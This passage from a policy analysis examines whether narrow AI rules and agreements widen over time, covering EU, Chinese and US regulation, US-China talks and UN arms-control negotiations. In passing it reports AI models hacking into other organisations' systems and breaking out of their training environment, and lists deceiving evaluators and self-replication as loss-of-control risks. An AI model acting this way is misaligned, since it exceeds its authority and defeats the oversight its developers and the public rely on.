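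Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under START despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the same for AI today, but might if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The objection therefore seems strong for rivals in normal times and weaker after a serious shock.

### Could a fixed list of risks contain the pressure?

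Governments might accept the technical link but limit its effects in the text of the agreement. The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), which sets out the proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, does this by limiting the compact to its four dangers. The compact includes rules for developers and what the group calls demand-side governance, in which importing countries set safety conditions for AI systems sold in their markets. Even countries with no frontier developers could enforce these conditions through certification, public purchasing or insurance rules.

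ICT4Peace (2026) proposes something similar, a "narrow binding core" for extreme risks that would apply only above a threshold of computing power and capability. It models this on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which it says governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. But the Basel III standards on bank capital were written for internationally active banks generally, and only some extra requirements were reserved for the most important ones.

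Exemptions can reduce much of the functional pressure to broaden narrow rules. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 block sensitive questions on two subjects and leave the model available for other work. Even the much stricter draft by Scher and colleagues exempts specialised uses such as self-driving cars. An agreement could similarly let inspectors test for four dangers but forbid them to ask about copyright, jobs or political content.

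But a list of risks does little to restrict which models inspectors examine, since the compact's threshold already covers frontier models whatever their use. The fourth risk, loss of control, is also broad. The ICT4Peace Foundation's account of it includes self-replication, acquiring resources, deceiving evaluators and unsupervised self-improvement, and nobody could test for all of that without studying a model's general abilities. The fixed list might keep inspectors out of unrelated subjects, but they would probably still need more authority over time. The Strategic Foresight Group itself accepts that governments would have to review the threshold as algorithms improve.

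Exempting places would weaken a limit on frontier training more than exempting uses. A self-driving car company that trains a small specialised model poses little threat to such a limit, but a military data centre could hold enough chips to train a frontier model. If governments left military sites out of the chip count, as the nuclear powers left their arsenals out of international safeguards, inspectors could not rule out that a banned training run had moved there.

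## Have narrow AI rules widened inside the EU, China and the United States?

The European Union, China and the United States have all regulated narrow parts of AI at home and then gone further. Their domestic rules are the closest AI has to a completed test of spillover, but widening rules at home is easier than widening a treaty between rivals. China has a single government, and the EU has a strong executive, the European Commission, and lets member governments outvote each other. An American president can direct federal agencies without another country's consent. None of the three has to verify what a rival is doing, because a regulator can demand documents from a company in its own market and punish it for refusing. Narrow rules that stay narrow even under these conditions are therefore unlikely to widen between rivals, while evidence that they do widen at home is only modestly encouraging.

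### The EU regulated uses, then models

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it didn't fit any of the categories.

Under the proposal, a small firm that built a CV-screening tool on a large company's language model would have to document the training data and check it for bias, but only the model's developer could do that properly. The firm would break the law unless the law also covered the developer, and extending it for that reason is an almost textbook case of functional spillover.

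EU governments took a while to accept that the AI Act should cover general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed leaving these systems mostly outside the law. France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022. On 6 December 2022 the governments agreed on a position that would extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to explain the change. Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute had been pressing for it since 2021, while Google and Microsoft wanted the burden to fall on companies that put models to risky uses.

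Before ChatGPT, negotiators had treated a general-purpose system mainly as a component of riskier systems. ChatGPT made it possible to regulate the models themselves, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on their developers, regardless of what their customers did. France, Germany and Italy resisted that November, preferring codes of conduct without initial penalties, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. In December the negotiators settled on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

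The light duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in many international proposals, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. The developer of such a model must also:

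- test it, including by trying to defeat its safeguards
- assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect it against theft and tampering

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Under it, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed global compact covers almost the same four. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties themselves are law. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

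Meanwhile, the EU has delayed its original use-based rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law, after companies complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. In May 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. They didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and they gave the AI Office more responsibility for applications that model developers build on their own models.

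The order of events is unusual for spillover, because the broad rules already apply while most of the narrow rules that led to them don't. Apart from the outright bans, which took effect in February 2025, officials had no experience of running the use-based system when they went beyond it. They noticed the gap while drafting the law. This is good evidence that a technical link can widen a law, but it doesn't support the advice to get a narrow agreement working first and then build on its success.

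### China reused a registry

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and covered subjects such as news feeds, addictive design and the schedules that apps set for delivery drivers. Companies had to list any algorithm that could influence public opinion in a new registry, along with an assessment of its risks.

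The CAC issued its next set of rules in November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. These covered synthetic media, including faked faces and voices, and used the same registry. The CAC then published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Providers whose services could influence public opinion had to use the existing registry and undergo a security assessment.

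Chinese regulators have since added a separate registration that providers must complete before they launch a chatbot or similar service. Technical guidance from 2024 requires providers to maintain at least 2,000 test questions and check their models' answers. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this registration.

Each new set of Chinese rules gave the CAC another kind of company to supervise with forms and staff it already had. The Financial Action Task Force widened in much the same way when it applied its existing reviews and lists to terrorist financing. ChatGPT made China's rules on generative AI urgent, but without the registry they would probably have come later or been harder to enforce. Cultivated spillover also seems likely, since the CAC drafted rules that enlarged its own role, though outsiders can see little of how Chinese ministries bargain.

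But the rules widened within the CAC's original concern, which was what the public sees and hears. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. A company could train a model that excels at designing pathogens, keep it in its own laboratory, and never register it under these rules. Much of the required testing concerns political content and discrimination. China has therefore given the CAC real authority over general-purpose chatbots because the public uses them, not because of their general capability.

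China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Legislators instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for research support and better monitoring of risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has kept regulating one subject at a time. It introduced detailed rules for labelling AI-generated content in September 2025 and proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions that December.

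Chinese institutions have gone further in guidance that doesn't have the force of law. The July 2026 GCSP article describes a framework from TC260, a national standards committee, with a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 operations. It also reports that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the consultancy Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release.

China's narrow rules may even have reduced the demand for a general law. Chinese officials can already block a chatbot they dislike, and a general law might slow an industry they want to promote. This would fit Schmitter's hypothesis that members who are satisfied with an agreement leave it alone, although nobody has shown that this is why the State Council dropped the law.

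### The American order on hacking

American officials were testing frontier models for several dangers before the White House issued an order about one of them. Since 2024, a Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements with the companies. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity.

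President Trump's June executive order, signed after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, is narrower. It calls for the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models fall under the order's voluntary scheme for early government access. Just Security considers the focus on cybersecurity worthwhile but thinks the review should have been mandatory, since developers can decline a voluntary one.

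The draft order had allowed 90 days of access. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to take place, after phone calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. They worried, among other things, that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The final version came twelve days later. It reduced the access period to 30 days and stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

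Events soon gave the objectors some support. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

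The June order probably did not lead to the export controls. The alarm over Mythos came before both, and the Commerce Department already had its export powers, which it had been using on AI chips since 2022. The alarm led officials to apply those powers to AI models. The controls were binding, but they covered only two named models from one company, which was already fighting the administration in court.

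Tillipman expects the order to become a requirement in practice more quietly, through government purchasing. An agency might first give bidders credit for taking part in the review, then make participation a condition of the contract. A contractor that uses someone else's model would pass the condition on to the model's developer. The main precedent is FedRAMP, a federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and eventually became law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors followed a similar path from a 2010 executive order.

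This is a plausible route to more authority, but Tillipman chose schemes that became mandatory and doesn't count those that stayed optional or disappeared. Industry also narrowed the Pentagon's rules and delayed them for years. A purchasing condition has less influence over a developer that doesn't depend on government customers, directly or indirectly.

It is hard to tell how far the June scheme has widened because the government has kept it secret. The White House declared the framework final on 3 August without disclosing its text, tests or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered.

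### Did the White House Accord grow from the order?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

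1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

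The accord's origins suggest that it didn't spill over from the June order, although it is much broader, as spillover would predict. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Administration officials also helped shape the text, but Stan's account doesn't mention the NSA or anyone's experience with the June scheme.

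The accord's four layers rely on private auditors and board committees, much as company accounting does. They don't use the order's classified test or period of government access either.

The autumn's alarm about AI safety explains more of the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems, and the accord commits companies to prevent models from accessing systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino links that wording to the incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Politicians were also facing an election on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough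 to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

Earlier government testing may have made outside audits slightly easier to accept. Four of the six signatories already had agreements with CAISI, so they were used to outsiders examining their models. But Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders did most to promote the accord, weren't among the companies Tillipman lists as having such agreements. Microsoft was, but it didn't sign, although its chief executive attended the lunch where the others agreed. Any effect of testing would also be partly due to CAISI's broader programme, which is older than the order.

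The June order and the September accord therefore look mostly like separate responses to the same problem, models that can hack, rather than cause and effect.

There is a better case that the accord led to the steps that followed it. Within a week, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and said its first official meeting, in October, built on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and one of its vice-chairs began work on a system for companies to report incidents. Members didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

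The accord had no timetable, so the task force and the companies agreed on one in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

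These dates make a vague promise easier to check, but they don't give anyone the power to punish a company that misses them, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so it could still become a step towards binding rules.

American states have gone further than the federal government. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York has adopted a reporting window of about 72 hours (GCSP describes both laws). Both laws predate the June order, so neither grew out of it. California's law is a reduced version of a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, whereas narrow-first advocates expect narrow rules to broaden over time.

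### The same shock, with and without earlier rules

| Measure | Covers models because of general capability? | Carries real authority? | Did a narrower rule help cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mainly as a draft |
| China's rules on generative AI | Only partly, since they apply to public services | Yes | Yes, through the registry and the CAC |
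| US order of June 2026 | Only partly, since the test is hacking ability | Not formally, though perhaps in practice | Little sign of it |
| White House Accord | Yes | No | Little sign of it |

Only the EU's rules meet all three conditions, though the narrow law was still a draft when it widened. It widened because of functional need, and ChatGPT's release then strengthened the new duties. In China, an ambitious regulator reused its tools after the same shock. In the United States, the evidence mostly supports shock alone as the explanation.

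ChatGPT reached all these governments at about the same time, which helps with the common-cause problem. The EU and China already had narrow rules in draft or in force, and by the end of 2023 both had agreed on or adopted binding rules that covered general-purpose models. Britain had no such law to extend, and it still had no binding rules for frontier developers when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. The US federal government imposed a reporting duty in 2023, but by executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025. This pattern fits the idea that a narrow rule matters most when the next shock arrives, because officials have something to amend.

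These are still only four cases, and they differ in other ways. The EU and China were already more eager to regulate technology, which could explain both their early narrow rules and their later broad ones. Both also had a standing body that could draft the next rule itself. The Commission could revise its plans for a law already under negotiation, and the CAC could add a category to its own registry. The staff of an AI treaty would normally have to persuade every key government before doing either.

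## Has the US-China understanding on nuclear weapons widened?

Only the leaders of the United States and China can widen an AI agreement between the two countries. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By November 2026 the two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, and American officials described a further agreement about military operations. This looks a lot like what advocates of starting small predict, which is that narrow agreements lead to broader ones.

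### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, about two months before Biden left office. Both governments included the sentence on nuclear weapons in their accounts of the meeting, but neither signed anything. The sentence leaves open whether AI may advise the person who decides on nuclear use, or sort the early-warning data that person relies on. It also gives neither government a way to check the other's compliance.

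According to the White House account, the two governments also said in 2024 that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". So they had already addressed military AI in general, though in words too vague for anyone to violate.

The concession was small, at least for Washington, because the Biden administration had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Britain and France had made similar declarations, so the main news was China's agreement.

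China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, accepts that the statement was brief and non-binding, but says the two governments agreed to more in it than they had on any other shared problem in 15 years. This is too generous, since Xi and Barack Obama agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and that agreement helped bring about a binding amendment three years later.

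Before the two governments agreed on the nuclear sentence, American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 for a general discussion of AI risk and safety. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The two governments therefore began with a broad dialogue, got little from it, and then agreed on one narrow point, which is the reverse of the order in the narrow-first account.

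### What Trump and Xi added in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. He and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new AI dialogue, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke that month about keeping advanced models from terrorists. Bessent's concern was access to models, which has little to do with nuclear launch.

Specialists were divided about the visit. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says it put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, is more cautious and refers to the new channels' "uncertain promise".

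Xi came to Washington in September. Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI development should always be under human control. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Their governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

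In the American documents, "super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for all AI, including ordinary software. An American promise to discuss SI is therefore about AI in general, not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities, which is what "superintelligence" usually means elsewhere. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's statement still used "AI".

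The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
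- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These rules are quite different. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, that would break the first rule but not the third. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, and it is hard to imagine a major operation that no human helped start. The United States again gave up little, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

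### Two accounts of the same meetings

The Chinese accounts differ from the American ones. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, quotes both governments' statements from September. China's account of Shenzhen comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and a longer Xinhua report in Chinese.

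| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "SI Dialogue", next exchange "by November" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military use (Shenzhen) | Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved | Not mentioned |
| AI in general (Shenzhen) | Bessent expected, before the meeting, to exchange methods for testing models | Xi called for guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control |

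In September the two texts matched closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The November texts did not match closely. Xinhua's longer report says that Trump suggested cooperating on farm products, energy and super intelligence, and that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Neither Xinhua report mentions military AI.

Bessent may still have described a real agreement. Xi's line about keeping AI under human control could cover military decisions, and the leaders may have said more in private than Xinhua reported. But China's government could more easily disown the Shenzhen agreement, which only an American official has described, than the Lima agreement, which both governments wrote down.

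### Did the November dialogue take place?

It isn't clear that the US-China AI dialogue has met. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to a Beijing Daily report. The talks were still pending on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) appeared. Neither Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session.

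The two governments may not see this as a broken promise. They had promised only an "exchange", without specifying who would take part or how long it would last, so they could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as one. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Still, a few minutes of talk between presidents would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who know how to test a model.

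In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the two sides expected to use such a meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the talks have come to general-purpose oversight, because officials would be discussing the models themselves before anyone had decided how to use them. But each government could take part without changing its own practices. For the talks to gain real authority, the governments would have to go much further, for example by agreeing on a common test that a model must pass before release.

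### What could the incident channel do?

The channel is broader than anything agreed in Lima. Bessent said that it was for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. AI incidents might include both a nuclear early-warning error and a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into a foreign company's computers. EconoTimes notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

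A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. It required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel has no such published duty. Even if it had one, neither government could easily prove that the other had failed to report an incident.

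A channel is also of little use if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

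The channel might still create some functional pressure. A government can't warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard about, so it needs developers to report accidents promptly. It also needs technical staff who can judge whether an incident is serious. If Washington required such reports because the channel didn't work without them, that would be spillover into domestic law. The White House's AI task force began work on incident reporting within weeks of the summit, but the summer's hacking incidents explain this at least as well as the channel does, and nobody involved seems to have given the channel as the reason.

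An earlier agreement between the same two governments, on hacking for commercial gain, never widened to other kinds of hacking. In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised not to steal trade secrets this way, and they set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline, much like the arrangements of 2026. The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun a year before the agreement. The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with another one, which met once, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the original promise. One case can't establish a pattern, but it does show that a dialogue and a hotline don't guarantee that an agreement will widen.

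### Did Lima lead to any of this?

Officials seem to have reused little from 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side in Geneva that year, while the Treasury secretary has been the main American voice on the 2026 dialogue. The September passages on the dialogue and the channel don't mention Lima.

The steps also came in an odd order if spillover caused them. If the nuclear rule had created pressure to cover connected subjects, other military uses should have come first, but the governments agreed on a general dialogue in May, an incident channel in September, and the military agreement last. With such pressure, officials would also have complained that they couldn't keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without covering other subjects too. They could have argued this because an AI system that launched a conventional attack might start a crisis that ended in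 nuclear war. Bessent instead said he wanted to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings between the two countries.

Three other causes fit the timing better:

- **Cyber incidents.** Mythos had alarmed officials in April, and OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment in July. A channel for incidents is an obvious response to these events, and a strange response to a statement about nuclear launch.

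- **Public alarm.** *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* says that the September announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Trump didn't want new guardrails, and a dialogue let him respond without any.

- **Trade bargaining.** The two delegations discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi had also planned four meetings in 2026. Leaders like to have something to announce at each one, and an AI dialogue costs much less than a tariff cut.

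A statement from Beijing gives the third explanation some support. On 28 September, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the AI dialogue. He presented it partly as a way to build a stable relationship with the United States, and stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI. He did not present the dialogue as the start of a joint system of control.

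Lima might have helped the military agreement a little. It gave officials in both countries wording on human control that their leaders had already approved, and reusing it is easier than negotiating new wording. An account by one of the negotiators, or an early draft that cited the 2024 text, would make this much more convincing. Even without Lima, the dialogue and the channel would probably have appeared at about the same time and in about the same form.

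| Step | Covers models because of general capability? | Carries real authority? | Did Lima help cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Yes, among other subjects | No | Little sign of it |
| Exchange on testing before release | Yes, if it happens | No | Little sign of it |
| Incident channel | Possibly, depending on what counts as an incident | No published duty to report | Little sign of it |
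| Military agreement | No, it covers a use | Very little | Plausibly, a little |

None of the four steps counts as spillover. The military agreement covers more uses of AI than the nuclear one, but it still covers only uses. The other three steps could reach frontier models but are not binding. If the Lima understanding did help to produce them, the result would be spill-around, meaning that cooperation extends to more subjects without gaining authority.

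### Trade talks and chip controls

While the two governments prepared to talk about AI in Shenzhen, the United States was making it harder for China to build AI. Days before the meeting, it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about this on 16 November, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI, according to China News Service. The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

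The meeting went ahead anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging while the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

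The talks seem more likely to have survived because so little was at stake than because both governments value them. China had no strong reason to cancel talks that required nothing of it, and the United States didn't have to offer anything on chips to get them.

The United States is acting alone on computing power, the subject most closely tied to oversight of frontier models. Companies that break its export rules can face heavy penalties. But the rules restrict China's access to chips without limiting what American developers train, so they do little to build a system that both countries would accept. They could even make one harder to build, because Chinese officials who already see American controls as an attempt to hold their industry back would have more reason to distrust a proposal to count chips.

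The controls may lose some of their bargaining value too. Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a licence but had ordered few, as it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, the United States will have less to offer in return for inspections, and US sales records will reveal less about how much computing power China has.

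A trade dispute is a more immediate threat to the dialogue than a disagreement about AI. In September the two governments extended their tariff truce by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) says that this left the main questions, including technology restrictions and supplies of rare earths, for the next round of negotiations. Trump and Xi will probably have to settle the truce's future when they meet in Miami in mid-December. If they fail, either government could suspend the AI talks in protest, as China did with nuclear talks over arms for Taiwan.

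## What became of the multilateral AI talks?

Larger groups of governments have also been talking about AI, in some cases for much longer than the United States and China have. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2023 they have also held summits on military AI and on AI in general, and set up United Nations (UN) bodies for civilian AI.

### Autonomous weapons: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

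The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from 1980, looks well suited to expansion because its members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. It has five protocols, on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, but members have not added one since 2003.

Experts discussed autonomous weapons at three meetings from 2014 to 2016, and members then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023, members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group would draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its report was due at the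 end of 2026, preferably a year earlier.

In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later that number had grown to over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing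 laws of war were enough.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last night. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but the account is detailed. The supporters first gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The text at about 2 a.m. still said that members would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. members would only "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions.

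The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write this instrument, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly right, since the group's task has moved from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. But the decision, an example of what Schmitter calls encapsulation, gives nobody any new power, and Russia and the United States can each block the next step too.

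The talks stalled because the governments with the most advanced weapons did not want the rule, even though the need for it was growing. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that some forces have already deployed, in a few conflict zones, armed drones that can strike targets independently. Even a strong protocol would have regulated only weapons, leaving governments and companies free to train whatever models they liked.

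### Military AI: more meetings, fewer signatures

Besides autonomous weapons, armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and advise commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to cover military AI as a whole.

| Summit | Text | Governments that endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60, including the United States and China |
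| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 that attended, without the United States or China |

None of these texts is binding. They became more specific over time, which might explain some of the lost signatures, but the change of government in Washington probably explains more.

The summits helped to put military AI on the UN's agenda, though they spread only discussion, not authority. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject. A committee of the Assembly approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The following year's resolution provided for a three-day meeting, held in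 Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Because the same two governments moved the subject from the summits to the UN, this is fairly good evidence that the summits led to the UN discussions.

The Assembly adopted that second resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 version, voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The delegation objected to where the three-day exchange of views might lead, since the meeting by itself could hardly have constrained the United States. Some European governments had a similar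 objection in the 1990s when they refused to give the European Community power over trade in services. The American vote is better evidence that governments refuse first steps for fear of later ones than MacCarthy and Schonander's prediction about China, because the American government gave that reason itself.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

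*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. The American, British and French governments voted against it, although all three had declared that humans should control nuclear launch. China, which had affirmed the principle in Lima a year earlier, abstained.

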